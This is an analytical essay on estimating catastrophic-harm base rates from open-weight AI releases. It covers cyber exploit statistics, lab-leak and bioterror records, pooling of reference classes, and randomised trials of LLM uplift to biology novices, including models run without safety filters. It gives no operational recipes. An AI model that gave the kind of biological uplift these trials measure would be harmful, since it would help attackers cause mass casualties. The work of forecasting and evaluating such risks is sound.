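WannaCry and NotPetya both exploited the same flaw, one of about 3,900 from 2017 to 2020 that had public exploit code, so the rate per flaw is about 0.03%. The rate per year is 25%, because both attacks happened in 2017 and only that year of the four had an attack that could have cost more than $1 billion.

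The two figures describe the same events. Nearly 1,000 flaws a year had public code, and a chance of about 0.03% for each flaw gives a roughly one in four chance of at least one such event in a year. Both figures are accurate, so someone could quote the 0.03% to make open release look safe or the one in four to make it look dangerous.

Question A asks about one model release, which is neither a single exploit nor a year's worth of them. Suppose that a model gives attackers *k* exploits they would not otherwise have had, each as dangerous as the average published one. The chance that at least one leads to a billion-dollar attack is then

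1 − (1 − 1/3,900)^*k*.

This gives 0.3% for ten exploits, 2.5% for a hundred and 23% for a thousand. Nobody knows *k* for any current model. The 0.03% in the table applies to a model worth no more to attackers than one average exploit, so it is probably far too low for a model like GLM-5.3.

All these numbers are based on a single exploit. With one bad year in four, the 95% confidence interval for the true annual chance of a bad year runs from 0.6% to 81%.

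### Which years count

Attackers exploited 5.4% of flaws with public code in the data for 1999 to 2017 and 20% in the data for 2017 to 2020. Better record-keeping explains most of the difference, so a forecaster who extended the increase into 2027 would mostly be projecting further improvements in record-keeping. The 16.5% figure for 2016 to 2018 fits Question A's window best, because that study followed each flaw for exactly a year.

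For rare events, moving the window by one year can change the estimate more than this. If the record of exploit code begins in 2018 instead of 2017, it excludes both of the expensive attacks, and the share of years with such an attack falls from one in four to none in three.

### Which events count

For Question B, the estimate is 0.9% a year if people caused no large epidemic after 1970, 2.7% if they caused the 1977 influenza, and 4.5% if they also caused COVID-19. The review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) supports the middle figure. It treats the 1977 influenza as an accidental release and leaves the origin of COVID-19 open. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* also attributes the 1977 outbreak to a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

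Dhawan and colleagues note that estimates of the 1977 epidemic's global death toll vary widely, so a forecaster could accept that people caused it and still exclude it from the class for killing too few.

The review also lists 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 infected people or animals outside the laboratory and 29 killed someone. If only the 1977 influenza passed the threshold in those 124 years, the formula that gave 2.7% gives 1.2%. The longer period is not obviously better, because few laboratories in 1901 could have started a pandemic. The list is also broad enough to include a 1955 polio vaccine that a manufacturer had failed to inactivate properly and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among English cattle.

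A forecaster can avoid the disputed epidemics by working from laboratory procedures. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from a detailed assessment of American research on dangerous viruses, which put the annual chance of an accidental pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. The paper doubles these figures to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies them by four because it assumes that the United States does a quarter of such research. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year, entirely below the range from the historical record. This estimate covers only one kind of research, so it would miss a vaccine trial like the one that may have caused the 1977 outbreak.

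### Median deaths and mean deaths

Suppose that 1,000 biological attacks take place. In 900 of them nobody dies, 99 kill ten people each, and one starts an epidemic that kills a million. The median attack, the one in the middle when they are ranked by deaths, kills nobody. The mean is the total divided by the number of attacks:

(99 × 10 + 1,000,000) / 1,000 ≈ 1,001 deaths.

The median and the mean are both correct. The median describes what the next attack will probably be like, but a planner needs the mean to estimate total deaths. The harm is heavy-tailed, with one attack in a thousand accounting for 99.9% of the deaths.

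A short record of such a harm is usually misleading. The Global Terrorism Database has 38 attacks with biological weapons. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being catastrophic, there would be a 96% chance that none of the 38 was. A forecaster who saw none would calculate a mean of about one death per attack, when the true mean would be a thousand times higher.

Simulations of natural epidemics show the same pattern. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year. In the simulations, respiratory epidemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year, but only 14% of years had more than 800 deaths. The 1.4% of epidemics that killed more than 50 million people caused 68% of all deaths. Some of the data and code are proprietary, so outsiders cannot fully check these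 numbers, but moderate errors would not close such a large gap between the mean and the median.

### From small attacks to large ones

If very deadly attacks are too rare to count, a forecaster can measure how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier, and extrapolate. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, did this with 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 to assess how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were. The official toll they used for New York was 2,749 deaths, almost six times that of the next largest attack.

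One of their simpler calculations uses a power law, a curve on which each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. It covers the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. The chance that one of these kills at least *x* people is

(*x* / 10)^−1.4.

The chance that any one attack kills at least 2,749 people is about 1 in 2,600. With 994 attacks, the chance of at least one that large is 32%. Clauset and Woodard's fuller method, which allows for uncertainty in the curve, gives 30% to 35%. Two other curves that fit the data about as well give 19% and 11%. By all of these estimates, an attack as large as 9/11 was unlikely in those forty years, but not extremely unlikely.

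The choice of class changes the estimate more than the choice of curve. When Clauset and Woodard separated attacks by weapon, the chance of one as deadly as 9/11 was 37% for explosives and 2.3% for chemical and biological weapons. The distribution of deaths has a heavier tail for chemical and biological weapons, but so few people use them that the total risk is lower.

The number of attacks matters just as much. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The estimated chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 in the decade from 2012 was 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000, and 64% to 94% with 10,000. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2014) answers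 that the sizes of attacks worldwide follow a remarkably regular pattern, so small attacks may indicate how likely large ones are. But they concede in their paper that the method assumes a stable process, which new technology could upset.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* applies the same idea to biological weapons. It assumes one attack a year and a probability of *x*^−0.5 that a deadly attack kills at least *x* people. This gives a 0.3% chance per year of an attack that reaches Question B's threshold of 100,000 deaths, which is also the median expert's estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

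The agreement is not very reassuring, because the curve and the assumed rate of one attack a year count different things. The curve covers only attacks that kill at least one person, but only one of the 42 terrorist incidents in the data behind the rate killed anybody. Counting only deadly attacks lowers the estimate to about 0.008%. That lower number is not clearly better, because the curve is fitted to chemical and biological attacks together, and almost none of those weapons could spread from person to person. The curve therefore cannot capture how an attack with a contagious pathogen could keep growing after the attacker had stopped.

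### Three estimates of deaths from biological misuse

In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives one of the few numerical estimates of the harm that open release would add. He expects releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons to cause about 100,000 more deaths a year, on average, than keeping such models closed with good safeguards. That is close to the comparison in Question B.

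His stated inputs do not quite reach his total. He puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million and thinks open models would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. Multiplying the two gives

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year.

To get 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million, or both would have to be somewhat higher. The phrase "somewhat more" than 0.1% could explain part of the gap. Greenblatt also mentions that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed and that one widely reported attack could inspire others. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, so a threefold gap is not a serious problem, but forecasters who start from the 0.1% will be using a different estimate from those who start from the 100,000.

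One commenter on *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* thought its 0.1% figure was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them, which suggests that few want to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agreed that this reduces the risk substantially, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify a probability this small.

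In GovAI's model, AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which leads to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. This increase of 0.85 percentage points is several times Greenblatt's, but the resulting death toll is about an eighth of his. The average epidemic in GovAI's model kills about 1.4 million people (12,000 divided by 0.85%), compared with 30 million in Greenblatt's estimate. The two estimates differ mainly in how bad an epidemic would be, so ranking them by probability alone would put the one with fewer expected deaths first.

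In a comment on the post, Vasco Grilo calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, or about 2.4 million people a year at today's population. Greenblatt's 100,000 would raise that by 4%. Grilo wrote that he had little idea whether this was too high or too low. The comparison can't settle the question because nearly all the deaths in his average came from natural epidemics, so a 4% increase in the total could still be a very large increase in human-caused deaths.

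His average also depends on a few disasters. Grilo (2024), in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, finds that 94% of epidemic deaths, measured as a share of population, came from epidemics that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. If the 1918 influenza killed 50 million of the roughly 1.8 billion people then alive, it accounts for about three-quarters of his figure. Starting the record in 1920 would cut the average to roughly a quarter of its value.

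### Whether small attacks would come first

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) looks at the typical attack instead, noting that the median incident by non-state attackers on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed nobody. The death tolls on that list have a heavy tail. Of the eight incidents with a known death toll, six killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and unconfirmed reports credit the Polish resistance with killing 200 German soldiers in the Second World War. The median is zero, while the mean is 26 with the Polish case and less than one without it.

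Alexander does not conclude that the risk is negligible, but he sees no need to spend political capital on banning open weights now. He argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first result would be something like an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one, and he expects governments to panic and ban open weights then, long before anyone could wipe out a town. He grants that the strongest objection is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement.

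Heavy tails support his claim about the order in which events would happen. In the invented example, 99 of the 100 deadly attacks are small, so the first would almost certainly be small. On the curve in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, only about one deadly attack in thirty kills more than 1,000 people.

The timing objection is much harder to answer. If warnings occur at a constant rate of *r* per year, the chance of none in *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). The table uses the historical rates of 0.8 attacks or attempts a year and one fatal attack every 42 years.

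| What would count as a warning | No warning in one year | No warning in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Any attack or attempt | 45% | 20% |
| Any attack or attempt, twice as frequent | 20% | 4% |
| A fatal attack | 98% | 95% |
| A fatal attack, ten times as frequent | 79% | 62% |

Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. The second row shows how much the higher frequency would raise the chance of a warning if a failed attempt is enough to alarm people. But his own example is an attack that kills someone, and if only fatal attacks count, even a tenfold increase in frequency would probably produce no warning within two years. Any warning would also require investigators to discover that the attacker had used an open-weight model.

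The warning also has to come early enough for governments to act before the dangerous model is released, because a ban cannot recall released weights. But small attacks do not always provoke a response in proportion to the danger. Thousands of deadly terrorist attacks preceded 9/11, including a 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center that killed six people, and the overwhelming reaction came only after 9/11, the largest. Madhav and colleagues describe a similar cycle of "panic and neglect" in public health, where spending rises in an emergency and falls soon afterwards.

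As a fallback, Alexander argues that hacking alone will get people's attention. Cyberattacks are certainly frequent enough to serve as warnings, and his argument is fairly strong for Question A. Yet Ukraine reported in July 2025 that attackers had used an open-weight model, and a year later Washington was still debating restrictions. Alarm about hacking might also lead only to rules about hacking, which would do little to reduce biological risks. For Question B, his argument gives some reason to hope for a warning, but not enough to rely on one.

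### Disagreements about the class and about the question

Many of the largest gaps disappear once people agree on the question. For billion-dollar attacks, the 0.03% is per exploit and the 25% is per year. Alexander's zero describes a typical past attack, while Greenblatt's 100,000 is an average over possible futures, including some with models more capable than any past attacker had, so someone could accept both. Their advice is also similar, since neither wants to campaign against open release at present. Greenblatt's reason is that open models might reduce what he considers a larger danger, people losing control of later AI systems.

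Other gaps between estimates remain even when the question is the same, because they come from the choice of cases in the class. The estimate for Question B changes fivefold depending on whether people caused the 1977 influenza and COVID-19. It changes far more, from 0.008% to 4.5% a year, depending on whether an epidemic started by an attacker would resemble past poisonings, laboratory accidents or natural pandemics. Grilo's figure of 2.4 million also reflects a choice of cases, because he averages over all epidemics, while Greenblatt considers only those that open models would add.

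Greenblatt and GovAI reach different estimates because they ask somewhat different questions and choose different reference classes. GovAI considers AI in general and only lone attackers. But the choice of class, between an epidemic that kills 1.4 million people and one that kills 30 million, accounts for more than the whole difference in expected deaths.

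## Combining several classes into one forecast

After the feature test, a forecaster may have several classes left, each giving a different number. Whether to add or average the numbers depends on how the classes are related, and no formula can settle that.

### Separate routes and rival estimates

A human-caused epidemic can start with a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. Both are possible in the same year, so the forecaster should estimate each route from its own class and then combine the results. If the routes are independent, the chance of harm by at least one of them is

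1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

The estimate for accidents is 2.7% a year, which counts the 1977 influenza as the only epidemic caused by an accident since 1970. The estimate for attacks is 0.3% a year, from the curve in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Adding them gives a combined risk of 3.0% a year. Averaging them would be wrong because the result, 1.5%, is lower than the risk from accidents alone.

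Keeping the routes separate also helps with the second half of Question B. If open release made attacks 50% more likely and left accidents unchanged, the total would rise by about 0.15 percentage points. Multiplying the combined 3.0% by 1.5 would give an increase of 1.5 percentage points, ten times as large.

The estimate for attacks is 0.3%, but counting only deadly attacks gives about 0.008%. Both figures are estimates for the same route, so they cannot both be right. The forecaster should pool them into one probability between the two rather than add them.

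Rates for different harms describe separate events, rather than different routes to one harm or competing estimates of one rate. In the record of exploit code, a billion-dollar cyberattack happened in one year out of four, and the curve gives a 0.3% annual probability of an epidemic started by an attacker. Averaging the two gives about 12.7%, which is not the probability of any event. It is half the cyber rate and about forty times the epidemic rate.

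Before pooling, the forecaster also has to replace any upper bound, such as the 35% for billion-dollar attacks involving earlier open-weight models, with a best estimate.

### Weighting past cases by similarity

One way to combine classes is to drop the boundaries between them. The forecaster counts every past case but gives more weight to those most like the new one. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, imagine a physician with records of many patients, few or none of whom match her new patient exactly. They propose

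*p* = Σ *s*ⱼ*y*ⱼ / Σ *s*ⱼ,

where *s*ⱼ is how similar past case *j* is to the new one, and *y*ⱼ is 1 if the outcome occurred in that case and 0 if it did not. If all the weights are equal, this is the base rate of the broadest class. If every case that differs from the new one gets a weight of zero, it is the base rate of the narrowest.

Billot and colleagues derive the formula mainly from two conditions. The order of the cases must not matter, and merging two sets of cases must give a probability between the ones the two sets give separately. Their proof requires at least three possible outcomes, though two of the researchers covered yes-or-no questions in separate work with Offer Lieberman. The condition on merging can fail when people learn from the cases which similarities matter, as they are likely to do with a new technology.

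Qwen2.5-Coder is the only "yes" among the seven open-weight models that have been out for at least a year, so equal weights give the earlier figure of 14%. If a forecaster instead gives a weight of 1 to Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 0.2 each to the much weaker GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama, the estimate rises to 1/4.6, or 22%. Halving Qwen2.5-Coder's weight because it was less capable than the other three models with a weight of 1 lowers the estimate to 12%. With only one "yes", the estimate depends mostly on how similar that model seems to the one being forecast.

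The formula is not useful for the $1 billion half of Question A, because if none of the seven models contributed to such an attack, every *y*ⱼ is zero and so is the estimate, whatever the weights. Billot and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be unreasonable when there are very few cases. They also don't say where the weights come from. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, suggest estimating them from the data, but seven releases with one "yes" are far too few for that.

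### Averaging probabilities or log odds

Two other methods keep the classes and combine their estimates. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes them as by far the most studied ways of pooling. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities,

*p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ,

with weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1. The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds instead:

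ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = Σ *w*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)).

Suppose the chance of some harm is 20%, 2% and 0.1% under three rival reference classes, and the forecaster weights them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average of the probabilities is 10% + 0.6% + 0.02%, or 10.6%. The log odds are −1.39, −3.89 and −6.91, and their weighted average is −3.24, which converts back to a probability of 3.8%.

The results differ because the logarithmic pool responds to ratios. If the lowest estimate were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the linear pool would still give 10.6%, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 1.5%. If it were zero, the logarithmic pool would give zero regardless of the other classes. A class with no recorded events should therefore never go into that pool as 0%.

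Each method assumes something different about where the estimates come from. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the linear pool is right when one of several models is roughly correct and nobody knows which. Each weight is then the probability that its class is the correct one. The logarithmic pool makes more sense if every estimate contains some information about the same quantity and an extreme number reflects strong evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this pool gives substantial weight to experts' low probabilities.

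That is a good reason to use it for experts, who may know why an event is nearly impossible, but a weaker reason to use it for reference classes, where a low rate may only mean that the record is short or that nobody was recording cases. The linear pool is usually the better default for rival classes.

The logarithmic pool can also give inconsistent answers. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses an example with three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging log odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The forecaster can scale the numbers up to 100%, but the probability of one event then depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

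Averaging log odds has often been more accurate than averaging probabilities when the estimates come from people. Across about 850 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, it had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for averaging probabilities, when both methods gave more weight to recent forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. For repeated forecasts by AI systems, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. Neither test combined estimates from rival reference classes.

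*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also proves that the Brier score of an averaged probability is never worse than the average Brier score of the individual forecasts. In the example above, if the harm does not happen, the pooled 10.6% scores 0.011, while the three estimates average 0.020. If it does happen, the scores are 0.799 and 0.808. Pooling therefore does at least as well, on average, as picking a class at random, but a forecaster who knew which class was best would do better to use it alone.

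The weights matter at least as much as the formula.

| Weights on 20%, 2% and 0.1% | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 14.4% | 8.0% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 10.6% | 3.8% |
| Equal | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 4.7% | 0.7% |

A forecaster could defend any of these weights, but from the top row to the bottom, the first method's result changes threefold and the second's changes elevenfold.

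### Hierarchical models

A class with four cases gives a poor estimate by itself, but throwing it away wastes information. A hierarchical model treats the rates of the different classes as scattered around a common mean and pulls each class toward that mean, most strongly when the class is small. In a simple version, the estimate for a class with *k* harms in *n* cases is

(*k* + *mμ*) / (*n* + *m*),

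where *μ* is the overall mean and *m* is the number of cases that the mean is worth. The invented classes below contain 16 harms in 100 cases, so *μ* is 16%, and *m* is set to 10.

| Class | Harms | Own rate | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 of 4 | 50% | 25.7% |
| Medium | 4 of 20 | 20% | 18.7% |
| Large | 10 of 76 | 13.2% | 13.5% |

The small class's estimate falls by about half, while the large class's hardly changes. If the small class had no harms, its estimate would be 11% rather than zero, which avoids the problem similarity weighting has with records that contain no harms.

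Analysts normally estimate *m* from how much the classes' rates differ. If the rates vary widely, the overall mean is a poor guide to any one class and *m* should be small. Three classes are too few to measure that variation well, so the choice of *m* is partly a judgement. The estimate for the small class is 39% with *m* at 2 and 19% with *m* at 50.

A hierarchical model can also give a starting estimate for a technology with no record. In the example, that estimate is 16%, with a typical error of about 11 percentage points because the classes vary that much. Once the technology has ten cases of its own, they count for half of the estimate.

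*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sets out a procedure for public works that ends with a similar step. Planners move their own estimate toward the class average, by an amount that depends on how predictable such projects are.

The method assumes the forecaster has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect a higher rate in one class than in another. This is plausible for successive open-weight models of similar ability, but false for a mix of hacking toolkits and 3D-printed guns, where pulling both rates toward a common mean would make both estimates worse. The classes must also share a unit, because averaging rates per flaw with rates per release gives a meaningless number.

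### Whether structured comparison improves forecasts

Experiments give some support to using several analogues systematically. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. In the structured version, experts listed past cases, rated how similar each was to the conflict and matched its outcome to one of the possible decisions. The forecasts an administrator then derived from this information were right 46% of the time.

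Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogues and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may already have known more, so the second analogue may not have caused the improvement. Even with the procedure, most forecasts across the whole group were wrong.

The procedure's result also depends on how the forecaster describes the target. Green and Armstrong applied the procedure to what they called the "global warming alarm movement", collecting analogues from the literature and from experts with different viewpoints. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles to contextualize* (2013), calls the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". Forecasters who describe the target as an alarm are likely to compare it with other alarms, and rating the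 similarity of each analogue carefully cannot correct for that.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested two kinds of business forecast. For private-equity investments, a reference class gave better forecasts than a few analogues the decision maker already knew. For film revenues, weighting past films by similarity gave better forecasts than regression models, which predict revenue from a film's measured features. Lovallo says in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that raters compared each film with 40 others, using little more than a poster and a one- or two-line description.

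McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a private-equity group that expected a return of about 50% on an investment. When the group filled in a table of similar investments, it found that the closest ones had returned less than half that. The exercise shows how far the inside and outside views can diverge, but not which was right about that investment. The article also quotes a film studio head who usually based a revenue forecast on one earlier film and had never used more than two.

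The largest experiment came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US government between 2011 and 2015. Each year's tournament had 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The team randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or less than an hour of training on comparison classes, averaging and common biases. Each year, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than untrained ones.

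In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which principles they had used. Forecasts explained with comparison classes had an average difficulty-adjusted score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.37 when trained forecasters ticked nothing and 0.49 for untrained forecasters. But the team randomised the training as a whole, not the use of this principle. People may have ticked "comparison classes" mainly when a question had obvious precedents, which would also make it easier to answer.

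All these outcomes are more ordinary than the harms in Questions A and B. Films earn their money within months, and a studio can choose among hundreds of comparable releases. The first half of Question A is fairly similar to a tournament question because it has a yes-or-no answer within a year. The results apply less well to the $1 billion half and hardly at all to Question B.

Good average scores are almost no evidence of skill at estimating rare disasters, partly because squared-error scoring barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. If an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the error adds only 0.009², or about 0.00008, to the expected penalty. No tournament of a few hundred questions could detect such a small difference, yet a planner who used that forecast would underestimate the expected deaths tenfold.

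### Overlapping classes and uncertain weights

Pooling counts the same evidence twice if classes share cases. Suppose "published exploits" gives 20% and another class gives 2%, so their equally weighted average is 11%. If the forecaster adds "leaked hacking tools", which draws on the same attacks and also gives 20%, the average rises to 14% without any new evidence. The three studies of exploited software flaws overlap in this way, as do the counts of biological attacks. Forecasters can avoid this double counting by grouping related classes, giving the group one weight and dividing that weight among its members.

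Averaging undercounts evidence that really is independent. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts both start at 50%, find separate evidence against a claim and end up at 25%. Combining their evidence would give 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. An average can't fall outside the range of its inputs, so it would be 25% in both cases. Past technologies seldom provide such separate evidence, so double counting is the more common danger with reference classes.

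The weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 used here are judgements about similarity, not measurements. Other fields can have better ways to set weights. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) learns the weights for AI forecasters from their past forecasts, and *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) sets them by how much each forecaster wagers. Reference classes for epidemics have no series of past forecasts from which to learn weights. A forecaster can still write the weights down before calculating the result, and should report "about 11%" instead of 10.62%.

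### Averaging away the tail

A pooled forecast can hide the possibility that matters most to a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two classes are equally plausible guides to AI-assisted biological attacks. If the attacks resemble past poisonings, there is a 1% chance each year of one that kills ten people, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. If they resemble pandemics, there is a 0.1% chance each year of one that kills 30 million, or 30,000 expected deaths a year. The ordinary average of the two figures is about 15,000 deaths a year, while the geometric mean, which averages their logarithms, is about 55.

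A planner deciding how much to spend on vaccines needs the 15,000 figure. It is safest to calculate the expected harm within each class first, then take the weighted average. Averaging the probabilities and multiplying the result by a typical death toll ignores how the size of disasters differs between classes.

Linear averaging can let one careless high estimate determine the result. A reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Averaging log odds gives about one in 20 million. People know how lotteries work, so they can reject the tenth estimate. But for a new technology, the high estimate may come from the only person who has noticed something the others missed, so the forecaster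 has to examine the reasons for it before deciding how much weight to give it.

### When to report a range

The forecaster can report a single number if every reasonable set of weights leads to the same decision. Suppose a company would delay a release if the chance of harm exceeded 1%. Seven of the eight results in the table of weights are above that level, so the company can act without deciding which weights are best. If the limit were 5%, four results would be above it and four below. In that case, the forecaster should report the range and explain which difference between the classes produces it.

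Some philosophers would keep the range of estimates instead of combining them into one number. *Opinion pooling*, a survey in the Cambridge Elements series, covers this approach, called imprecise probabilities, along with the linear and geometric methods. Forecasting tournaments and cost-benefit calculations still require one number, so the most useful forecast gives the range and the single number, along with each class's estimate and weight.

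To estimate the total risk in Question B, a forecaster would therefore pool the competing estimates within each route, then combine the routes. For accidents, the historical record gives 2.7% a year. The estimate from laboratory procedures, without its allowance for deliberate misuse, ranges from 0.008% to 0.4%. It leaves out vaccine trials, so it might get a weight of 0.3. Using its upper end would then lower the accident risk to about 2.0%. For attacks, weighting the estimates of 0.3% and 0.008% equally gives 0.15%. The combined risk is about 2.2% a year, with a range from about 0.02% to 4.8% if the upper end also counts COVID-19 as human-caused.

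Most of that 2.2% comes from one epidemic in 1977, which had nothing to do with AI. A decision about open release depends far more on the 0.15% for attacks, where the two estimates differ by a factor of almost 40.

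## Adjusting the base rate for what current models can do

Pooling gave a risk of 0.15% a year for an epidemic started by an attacker, but that figure is based on attacks by people who had no AI to help them. To adjust it, a forecaster can split the path to harm into steps, identify which ones a model changes, and multiply only the estimates for those steps. This is easier to defend than doubling the whole figure, or multiplying it by ten, on a general impression of how good the models are.

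### Splitting the path into steps

To start an epidemic, someone has to decide to try, obtain materials, complete the laboratory work and escape the police, and the pathogen then has to spread. The annual risk is

*a* × *m* × *l* × *e* × *s*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and the other letters are the chances of success at each later step, given success at the earlier ones. If a model raises *l* by 30% and changes nothing else, the whole product rises by 30%. The forecaster can therefore adjust a historical rate without knowing the value of any step, as long as they can estimate how much each one changes.

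GovAI's scenario of strong AI help changes only two of the six quantities in its model of lone attackers: the share of people able to make a virus and the share who would try. The share able to make one rises from 20% to 40% among biologists with laboratory doctorates, and from 1% to 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. The number of people able to engineer a virus grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual risk grows only sevenfold because GovAI assumes the newcomers are much less likely to try. Eleven outside reviewers gave somewhat lower estimates of the annual risk, with medians of 0.1% before strong AI help and 0.6% after.

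Multipliers don't work when the base success rate is too high or is zero. A step that already succeeds half the time cannot become four times as likely to succeed, and if a step has never succeeded, any multiplier leaves its estimated rate at zero. In those cases the forecaster has to estimate the new success rate directly, as GovAI does for each group.

### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on the laboratory step comes from a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants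 worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks, with no training except in safety and in using AI. Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus involved does not cause disease.

In Active Site's trial, four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. In GovAI's scenario, a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Active Site's result makes a gain that large unlikely for mid-2025 models.

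The trial does not rule out a smaller effect. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks as a sequence, the estimate was 1.3, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate for the sequence is the one to use for *l*. Cubing 1.4 for the three tasks would give 2.7, which is above the top of the range for the sequence.

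The participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so the trial gives no multiplier for *m*. They may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. One of the trial's researchers points out in a post for METR (2026) that such a trial measures the model and its users together, and that outsiders may need months to build the tools that make a model most useful. An attacker who has downloaded a model has time to build those tools.

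AI helps novices much more with tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI beat novices with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) puts the AI group's accuracy at 4.16 times that of the internet-only group, and contrasts this with the modest gains in the laboratory. A forecaster who applied the 4.16 to the entire path would be assuming that AI helps as much with laboratory work as it does with answering questions.

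### What newer models might change

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so its result was already dated when Active Site published it. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One core task included a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having made it correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a choice that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 finished the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

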